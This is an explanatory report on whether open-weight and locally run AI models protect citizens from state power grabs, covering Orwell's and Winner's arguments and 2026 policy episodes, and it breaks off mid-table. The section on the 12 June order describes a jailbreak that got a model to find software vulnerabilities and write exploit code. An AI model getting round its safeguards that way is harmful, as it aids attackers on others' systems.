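# Decentralized access to AI as a protection against state power grabs

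## What is decentralized access to AI, and what is a state power grab?

Decentralized access to AI means that many independent people and organizations can use capable AI and no single one can cut off the others. A state power grab occurs when people who control a government seize or entrench power unlawfully or illegitimately. Some open-source software advocates and some civil libertarians argue that a government will find it harder to use AI to dominate its citizens if it cannot monopolize the technology. Critics answer that wide access also arms criminals and terrorists, and that a state would still have more computing power and force than anyone else. Both sides rely on technical facts about how AI models work and who holds them.

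### Weights, training, inference and compute

This report is about general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI model of this kind learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or carry out tasks on a computer. The core of the model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

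Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions. Training and inference both need compute, meaning computing hardware and processing power, mostly specialized chips such as graphics processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Answering one question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that, although inference has become more expensive since developers began training models to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Someone who could never afford to train a model may still be able to run one if the developer releases the weights.

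A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights, so others can use it only through the developer's service or a partner's. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many people call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that Meta published the weights of Llama 3.2 but not its training data, and that the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether open or closed.

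### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model in six steps, from fully closed to fully open, based on what the developer gives away. For a citizen worried about losing access, a slightly different order is more useful, based on how much the user depends on someone else's continued cooperation.

| Degree of access | Who can cut the user off | Who can see the user's queries |
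|---|---|---|
| One closed provider | The provider | The provider |
| Several competing closed providers | Each provider, from its own service only | Whichever provider the user picks |
| Open weights hosted by a company | The host, though another host can offer the same model | The host |
| Open weights run locally | Nobody at a distance, once the user has the weights and the hardware | Nobody, unless someone gets into the device |
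| Ability to train new models | Suppliers of chips, data-centre space and electricity | Nobody outside, if the trainer owns the hardware |

A closed provider runs the model on its own servers, so the user's text and the model's replies pass through them. Researchers call the more deliberate versions of this "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as an interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Developers have a good reason to want these controls, because they can use them to stop somebody who is looking for help with a weapon. But the provider would use the same controls to shut out a dissident if it chose to or had to.

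If one company bans a customer, competition between closed providers lets the customer switch to another. Competition helps much less if all the companies adopt the same policy or if one government has authority over them all. Switching also spreads the record of a person's queries across several companies' servers without erasing any of it.

With hosted open weights, the company that runs the model need not be the one that built it. The host can still close an account and read what passes through its machines, so day to day the user is about as exposed as a customer of a closed provider. But the identical model is available from other hosts or as a download, so a newspaper or union that loses its account does not have to start again if it has built its tools around that model. The developer cannot prevent this by later changing its mind about releasing the weights.

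Running the weights locally, on hardware the user owns, removes the last outside party involved and keeps sensitive data on the user's own device. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the ability to run and adapt a model locally among the distinctive properties of open weights, along with two it presents as concerns: the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about rescinding access. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, from which most people download models, can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already stored a copy keeps it.

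This independence has limits. Solaiman warned in 2023 that consumer hardware was unlikely to support large and powerful models, so people who can download such a model may still be unable to run it. The developer's choices also remain in the model's weights. In *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) recounts how users found that DeepSeek's models censored topics that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity retrained one of these models, R1, to remove the censorship. Stanley is unsure how thoroughly retraining can do this, particularly if a developer filtered out the material before the main training began, but outsiders could not attempt it with a closed model.

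Governments value this independence too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need open-weight models that no vendor's policy can withdraw and that they can adapt on classified data without a vendor's involvement. An open release lets a ministry, like a dissident, use a model even if the company that made it would refuse. Where that refusal would have been a check on the state, open weights weaken the check.

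Running models locally also protects access only to models that already exist. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further for some purpose. Nobel and colleagues argue that weights are not enough to rebuild the model or change its design without the original training data, so no outsider could have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. If developers stopped publishing weights, local models would keep working but slowly fall behind. People who can train new models avoid this problem, but there are few of them at the prices that Bengio and colleagues report. Pooling effort can let more people train models. Solaiman describes BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers that openly developed a language model called BLOOM. People who train their own models still depend on suppliers of chips and power, though not on other developers, and a large training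 run is hard to hide.

### Three forms of state power grab

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay that draws on the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. People who control a government can illegitimately increase their power in more than one way, and AI plays a different role in each.

A state power grab can be sudden. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines a coup as an illegal attempt by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, or self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes full power at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five executive coups in democracies in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. The share of successful coups that came with a promise to restore democracy through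 elections rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards, but most of these promises meant little. The new worry is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI to do work that once needed many cooperating people.

In gradual entrenchment, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through votes, referendums and decrees, so that each step can pass for the will of the people. Surveillance and censorship are among the tools. In her account of Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, new laws made it easier to block websites and identify internet users, and another law let the national intelligence agency collect data from any entity in the country without a judge's permission. On its face, a law like that would cover a chatbot company's query logs. Within six months of a 2014 law on judicial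 appointments, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Much of this was formally legal, so the definition of a state power grab has to include illegitimate acts as well as unlawful ones. Bermeo found that executive aggrandizement was becoming more common while open-ended coups and executive coups declined.

The remaining form, exclusive government control of the strongest AI, is not in Bermeo's scheme because it depends on technology that did not exist when she wrote. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, illustrates this form with an invented scenario. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into one classified project. A few years later, people connected to the project or the leading companies have the most advanced systems, while most citizens have limited consumer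 versions.

Exclusive control is more a position than an act. A government could gain it lawfully and for defensible reasons, and might never abuse it. It belongs with the other two because it would make both of them easier, and because a government that used it to escape courts, legislatures and elections would have entrenched itself as surely as if it had staged a coup. The scenario also shows that "monopoly on AI" is ambiguous, since its citizens do have AI, but not the most capable AI. Decentralized access can end a government's monopoly on capable AI without ending its monopoly on the most capable AI.

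### Corporate monopoly

Much of the writing on concentrated power in AI is about companies rather than states. Solaiman's discussion of it concerns large technology firms whose data, computing infrastructure and commercial reach give them outsized influence over how AI develops. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports the argument that open weights could check the power of such firms or spread the economic benefits more widely. Other authors treat the two dangers together. Stanley, for example, writes that open research will lower the chances that "any one company or nation" will dominate the technology, and the distinction may not matter for his purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by listing the deconcentration of markets and the decentralization of governance as distinct benefits of open weights.

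The distinction matters because solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. If ten closed providers of equal size replaced a single dominant one, the monopoly would be gone, but a government with authority over all ten could still order each of them to drop a customer or hand over records. If a single company instead published the best open weights and kept the training data to itself, it would dominate the market for successor models, as Nobel and colleagues say of Meta and Llama, but no government could recall the copies already on people's machines. Companies can overcharge, refuse service and lobby, but unlike states, they do not command an army or a police force.

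80,000 Hours distinguishes power grabs over institutions from the slower effects of extreme wealth, but expects each to make the other easier. In a scenario it describes, company executives sit on the government's AI council and become strong enough to take it over.

### What a hedge is

Few advocates would say that a power grab is certain, so the case for decentralized access is best understood as a case for a hedge: a measure taken in advance that costs something now and pays off if a bad outcome occurs. Fire insurance is the familiar example. A household pays every year, in nearly every year it gets nothing back, and this does not show that the money was wasted. In the simplest terms a hedge is worth having when

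*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of that loss that the hedge would prevent, and *C* is the hedge's cost. With a fire risk of one in a thousand a year and a house worth $300,000, full cover is worth $300 a year on this rule. Most owners would pay more, because the loss would ruin them.

Wide access to AI differs from insurance in who bears the burden. Much of the harm falls on the victims of criminals who use the same models, and those people may never have agreed to the risk. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a released model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions can accumulate into a large one. Wide access is also harder to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a household can cancel a policy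 that has become too expensive. And it is less certain to protect people than insurance is to pay out, because the government it is meant to guard against would have every reason to stop it from working.

Whether decentralized access to AI makes sense as a protection against state power grabs depends on four questions. Can a government cut off access through the companies that run models or the sites where people download them? Is the AI that people can still use good enough if the state has something better? Does it counter the powers a state would use, which include soldiers and prisons as well as software? Is the harm from misuse acceptable, given that it occurs whether or not anyone attempts a power grab?

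## Why would wide access to AI protect citizens from their government?

The idea that a technology's cost affects how free people are is much older than AI. In October 1945, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to make, which he thought was the question that mattered most to the public.

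### Cheap weapons and costly ones

Orwell argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the flintlock musket made the success of the American and French revolutions possible, because it worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it, it was easy to smuggle and it used little ammunition, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence and sometimes win. After that, he thought, every military advance favoured the state over the individual. The number of states able to wage war on the grand scale fell from five in 1939 to three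 by 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to strengthen the trend, because only three or four countries had the industry to build it.

Orwell's rule applies only to the dominant weapon of its time. The weapon must not depend on huge industrial plants, and it helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Orwell also expected exceptions. He thought that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralized police state, but it might also have brought back barbarism. He recalled that people had once expected radio to bring nations together, whereas in his judgement it had cut them off from one another.

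Thirty-five years later, the political theorist Langdon Winner asked more carefully, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), what it could mean for a technology to be democratic or authoritarian. A technology may *require* a certain arrangement of power to work. Winner thought the atom bomb, for example, needs a rigid chain of command under any regime. Or a technology may only be *strongly compatible* with an arrangement. Advocates of solar power made this weaker claim, arguing that it makes sense to build solar equipment in small, scattered units that local people can understand and manage, though solar power does not require democracy. Winner doubted that solar power was democratic by nature, because its effects would depend on which hardware people chose and which institutions they built around it.

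Winner also showed that a machine can concentrate power without anyone intending it to. His example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner added that a society has by far the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit make it hard to change.

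### Three tests for language models

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applied both arguments to language models in a four-part series in August and September 2025. In the first part, *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), he recalls that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in 2022, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a model. By 2025, more organizations could build models, and people could do useful work with small ones on their own machines. He now saw reasons to hope that AI would be more like a musket or, in Winner's terms, more like a solar panel than a nuclear reactor.

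In Stanley's worst case, one or a handful of organizations control the models that everyone uses. They could filter what people learn, build subtle biases into the answers, keep records of users' questions and refuse to serve some people. He compares them to the credit card companies, which have blocked payments by journalists whom government officials disfavoured. The government in this scenario needs only influence over the companies, not any AI of its own, and Stanley notes that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments.

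He proposes judging which way the technology is heading by what it costs to train a model, whether people can run the models they want on local hardware, and how healthy open models and open research are.

*Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025) was cautiously hopeful about training. Stanley argued that making the initial training run ever larger had begun to bring much smaller gains, so AI research would look less like the Manhattan Project. The later stages of training cost tens of millions of dollars, which many organizations can afford, and engineers were learning to spread a training run across distant computers. But he also thought that the rising cost of inference, driven partly by longer documents, favored whoever had the most compute. His hopeful argument about training has held up badly. The gains from larger training runs did not stay small, and in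 July 2026 the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, put the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

Stanley's case for local models is stronger. *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025) describes how developers shrink a model, for instance by training a small model to match a large one's estimates of which word comes next, or by storing each weight with less precision. These methods often reduce quality surprisingly little. Stanley thinks local models will also become more popular if frontier progress slows, if specialized models prove more useful than general ones, or if people and companies refuse to send private data to someone else's servers.

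Stanley contrasts this with the history of email. Anyone can run a mail server, yet most people use Gmail or one of a few other big services because it is easier. He describes the ability to leave these services as an escape valve. As a hedge against a power grab, it matters less how many people use local models in an ordinary year than whether a newspaper or a dissident can switch to one when needed. But small models get much of their ability from larger ones, so somebody has to keep training and releasing large models.

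That is why Stanley's list includes the health of open research. He puts much of his hope in researchers, who like to publish and receive credit for their work. They also change jobs often, helped by California's restrictions on non-compete clauses, and take ideas with them. He finds it hard to imagine one company or nation keeping a breakthrough secret for long. This is a good reason to expect ideas to spread between laboratories, but a weaker reason to expect them to reach citizens, because a researcher who moves from one closed company to another doesn't give the public anything to download.

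Stanley's tests measure whether citizens will have AI, but a full statement of the argument must also address whether having it would restrain a government.

### The argument step by step

The case for wide access as a protection against the state can be set out as follows.

1. Capable AI gives those who control it power over other people. (Empirical)
2. A government that alone controls capable AI, or decides who else may use it, can dominate its citizens more easily. (Empirical)
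3. People should not have to depend on their rulers' goodwill to remain free. (Moral)
4. If many independent people hold capable AI, a government will find it harder to dominate them. (Empirical)
5. People can keep hold of capable AI even when a government wants to take it away. (Empirical)
6. The freedom that wide access protects is worth the harm that it allows, and no safer measure would protect that freedom as well. (Partly moral, partly empirical)

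*Conclusion:* A society should keep capable AI in many hands and should not let its government monopolize it.

The claim about goodwill can hold even if the present government is good. Constitutions limit good governments too, because nobody knows who will govern next. Most people in a democracy would accept this, so the disagreement is mainly about the rest of the argument.

Someone can share all the values behind the argument and still reject its conclusion on factual grounds. Access to AI may not make citizens any harder to dominate if the state will always have far better AI, or if AI is little use against police officers. Orwell's rule would explain how owning a tool helps people resist, but it applies here only if AI meets his conditions. Someone could also accept every factual claim and still object that the protection doesn't justify the harm to victims of misuse, and measurement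 can't settle how much of that harm is acceptable.

### The Second Amendment version

Some American gun-rights advocates make the argument most bluntly. Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group that also invests in companies it believes will increase individual freedom, published *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* in July 2026. This was after the public had lost access to Fable, a model made by Anthropic, for 20 days. The group observes that people usually defend technological freedom as free speech, under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It thinks the Second Amendment fits better as technology becomes more dangerous, because that amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms despite the danger. On this view, dangerous technology should be decentralized, and the good that results will counteract the bad.

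The essay's main evidence is the internet, which grew enormously with relatively little regulation. That supports a claim about prosperity more than one about tyranny, and the internet's dangers may be a poor guide to AI's. A reader makes a more practical argument in a comment below the essay. Governments can easily put pressure on companies with large losses and huge physical needs, the reader writes, but they lost the old fight over encryption mostly because they could not stop the software. On this argument, citizens are protected because restrictions are hard to enforce, and a legal right to the technology matters much less.

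*The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025) is mostly about national strength, though it sounds like a defense of wide access to AI as protection against the state. Katherine Boyle, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), points out that the Second Amendment is the only one to name a specific technology, "Arms". She derives from this tradition a broader American belief in the right to use technology, if necessary as force. But she also praises the period when the Department of Defense bought most integrated circuits (72 percent in 1965), and says the technology industry has a duty to build in the national interest. An industry that follows this advice will put its best work in the government's hands, and nothing in her argument would help a citizen threatened by their own government.

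### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, supports decentralization but does not think it is enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that are more useful for defending people than for attacking them and that do not give a central authority more power. The "d" stands for several words, including "decentralized", "democratic" and "defensive", and "acc" stands for "acceleration". His examples include better cybersecurity, air filters, sensors that detect new viruses, and tools that help people judge what is true.

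Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. If everyone received powerful AI under those conditions, people might escape dictatorship by the group they fear most but still face constant risk of catastrophe, until someone took permanent power as their protector. Buterin is just as wary of relying on central control for safety, because the central authority is often the source of the danger. He expects any AI safety rules a government passes to exempt, by default, its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

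Buterin mostly wants defensive tools, unlike Orwell's democratic weapons, which were good for insurrection. If a country's computers and hospitals are well defended, a would-be strongman has fewer emergencies to exploit and police have fewer easy ways into private devices. These defences do less to help remove an entrenched ruler, and they would also protect the ruler's own computers.

Buterin also accepts some limits on AI. He favours making people legally liable for the damage they cause with it. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every device, so no government could quietly exempt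 its army. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware. He regards these measures as a way to gain time, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### Checks and balances

The computer scientist Boaz Barak relies more on institutions than on devices to protect citizens. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he recalls that in the 1960s many people on the left associated computers with the military and large companies such as IBM. A group of Californian hobbyists believed that small, cheap machines could make computing liberating, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

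Barak would like AI to take a similar path but concedes that it isn't doing so. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's resources and its performance, indicate that more compute, data and power produce more intelligence. AI is therefore moving into ever larger data centres, and he worries that concentration of power could be the default outcome. But he doesn't think scaling determines the political result, because legislators and institutions can decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom. His rule that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence" applies to governments, companies and AI systems themselves.

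Barak also takes the dangers seriously, and works on AI safety. He argues against central control for safety's sake because governments have used real threats to take away freedoms before. There were Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy era, and real terrorists when the National Security Agency built the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed, but Barak thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He wrote the essay after a conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and adds that his views do not represent Altman, OpenAI or Harvard.

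Barak drops the claim that AI will become small and cheap, so the facts that weaken Stanley's argument don't weaken his. But his version depends instead on law and politics, which a government bent on seizing power would attack first. He also leaves open whether publishing weights is the best way to prevent a monopoly, although he lists America's weak position in open-weight models among the bad signs for a decentralized future.

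Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* also appeals to the balance of power to argue that everyone should have "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, the essay argues, courts would become less fair, but if everyone had one, they would become fairer than they are today. When discussing criminals, however, the essay says that police and armed forces will have more compute than individuals and sometimes better models, and that society makes sure its defenders always keep the advantage. It also proposes that AI companies give the government new models before their training is complete. These positions are compatible if the government is trustworthy, but if it is not, the advantage that keeps criminals in check also works against citizens. Meta also has a commercial interest, since it plans to offer personal AI agents to billions of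 people, and customers who use an agent through Meta's service still depend on Meta.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged the US government not to crack down on open-weight models. The letter, which IT-Online printed in full, makes a different case from the one above.

The letter mainly argues that open weights increase competition, lower prices, free customers from dependence on a single supplier, and let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own. It says the United States will lead in AI if the country spreads the technology through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. On safety, it acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside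 researchers will find flaws that a closed company might miss. It calls for more compute for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared data and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models.

The letter's signatories describe the government as a customer and a policymaker, never as a danger. They cite the US military and federal agencies' use of open-source software as a point in the software's favour. Their concern about advanced AI "behind a small number of closed models" is that a few companies would become points of failure. They apply the word "sovereignty" to institutions and to the country. A citizen who fears the state could still use one of their arguments, that running a model on one's own equipment brings independence, but the letter addresses it to companies that worry about their suppliers.

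Its supporters had strong reasons of their own to back it. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Palantir sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, so it is unlikely to have signed out of opposition to state power. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leaders in closed models, had not signed, and argued that they would gain most from a crackdown. By 27 July the list had grown to more than 70 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. IT-Online's introduction to that longer list still described OpenAI as lobbying for more restrictions.

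These companies' commercial motive doesn't make their argument wrong, but it does suggest when citizens can count on them. They have a strong reason to resist a law that bans open weights, because it would hurt their business, but much less reason to resist a government that leaves the market alone and buys their products to watch its citizens. Konwinski's essay has a related gap from a citizen's point of view. He wants a well-funded research commons where independent scientists could work at the frontier, but he is concerned with power concentrated in private laboratories, and his plan relies partly on public money.

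### How well the weapon comparison fits

AI only partly meets Orwell's conditions. Training a frontier model is like building a battleship, in that only a few organizations can do it, but copying a model whose weights have been published costs almost nothing. Open weights therefore spread more easily than any weapon on Orwell's list, including the rifle, which had to be made in a factory and carried across borders.

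In the age of the rifle, a large population with rifles could be a match for a much smaller army, because each rifle needs a person to fire it. The amount of work an AI model does depends on compute, which determines how many copies its owner can run and for how long. If a government runs the same open model as its citizens on a thousand times as much hardware, it can get something like a thousand times as much work from it, however few people it employs. Using a model also consumes compute, much as firing a rifle consumes ammunition. Orwell valued the rifle partly because it used so little ammunition, whereas Stanley found that AI models were coming to need more compute for each use.

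A language model can help a citizen search thousands of government records, write software or check an official's claims, but unlike a rifle, it cannot make an arrest dangerous for the police. Stanley's own comparison with the photocopier fits these uses better. Soviet dissidents copied forbidden texts, and Daniel Ellsberg copied the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War before leaking them. Copying helped people learn what the authorities wanted to hide, and what happened next depended on whether there were newspapers, judges or voters able to act on it. Stanley adds that the copier's advantage can be reversed, because some machines mark each page in a way that identifies the machine and even its operator.

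The gun comparison has another weakness, which is that it could help a government justify surveillance. Winner saw a similar danger in the 1970s, when planners proposed to run nuclear reactors on plutonium, which terrorists or criminals might steal to make a weapon. He expected this risk to justify background checks, wiretaps, informers and perhaps martial law, for ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. He cited the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who thought that after a theft the case for searching the whole country to recover the material would be overwhelming. Model weights are harder to guard than plutonium, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and once a developer publishes them anyone might have them. A government that convinced the public that open models were this dangerous would have an excellent excuse to search people's computers. Advocates who say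 that citizens should have AI because it is a weapon make that excuse easier to believe.

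## Can a government cut people off from a model that a company runs?

The argument for wide access assumes that people can keep using capable AI even when a government wants to take it away, but a company that runs a model can cut them off when the government tells it to. In June 2026, the US government sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that night the company switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world. A company can also refuse a government's demands. A few months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon had responded by shutting the company out of defence work.

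### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use for defending computer systems.

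Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an export control, a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. Bloomberg saw Lutnick's letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he didn't explain why these two models needed restricting.

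The order did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, but they lost access along with everyone else because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls a global shutdown the path of least resistance for a service whose customers all share the same cloud system. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, now advises businesses to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of people who use AI. If AI companies build such controls, the next order will disrupt fewer people, but a government will also find it easier to cut off only one group.

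The firm describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they understood his letter to be an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. They asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice required by law before it controls an emerging technology, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, who had tested the models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. An official can send such a notice to a single company, and it can take effect before anyone outside the government has seen the evidence.

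### The security concern

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Claude, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

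Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the tests were right, the order took a product away from the public while attackers still had the reported ability. The members of Congress had asked about this, including whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things.

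Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, since probably no model resists every jailbreak.

### Access on the government's terms

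On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In his letter, which Axios quotes, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

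*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. According to Anthropic's own, more detailed account, the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

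Most of these are ordinary security measures, but they matter to someone who fears the state. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A company that stores queries, searches them for misuse and reports what it finds to the government is well placed to catch a criminal hacker, and would be equally well placed to inform on an activist if a government widened the definition of misuse.

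OpenAI limited access to a model at the government's request, without a formal order. It delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Sam Altman said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". When officials judge whether a model is safe, their decision applies to everybody, but if they approve customers, they can exclude a newspaper or a human rights group by leaving it off the list, without accusing it of anything.

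This was not a power grab. The government was apparently concerned about cybersecurity, Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and Lutnick lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The published letters contain no sign that officials wanted to silence Fable's users or keep the model for themselves. But the episode showed that one department can take a model away from the whole public within hours. An official with worse motives could send the same letter, even to every major AI company at once.

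The government may not have to use the power again. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off its models at will, could hinder the sale. A company in that position has good reason to keep officials happy before they ask for anything.

### When a company refuses the state

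In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company withheld some uses of its model from the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using versions built for national security work in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

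In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but current models were not reliable enough to control them.

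He objected to mass surveillance more on principle, and this objection bears directly on the fear of a state power grab. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a full picture of each person's life, for the whole population. So a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled out this kind of surveillance.

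Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department's complaint was about who should decide how Claude was used. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

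Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March, the department issued the formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### What the courts decided

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
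|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
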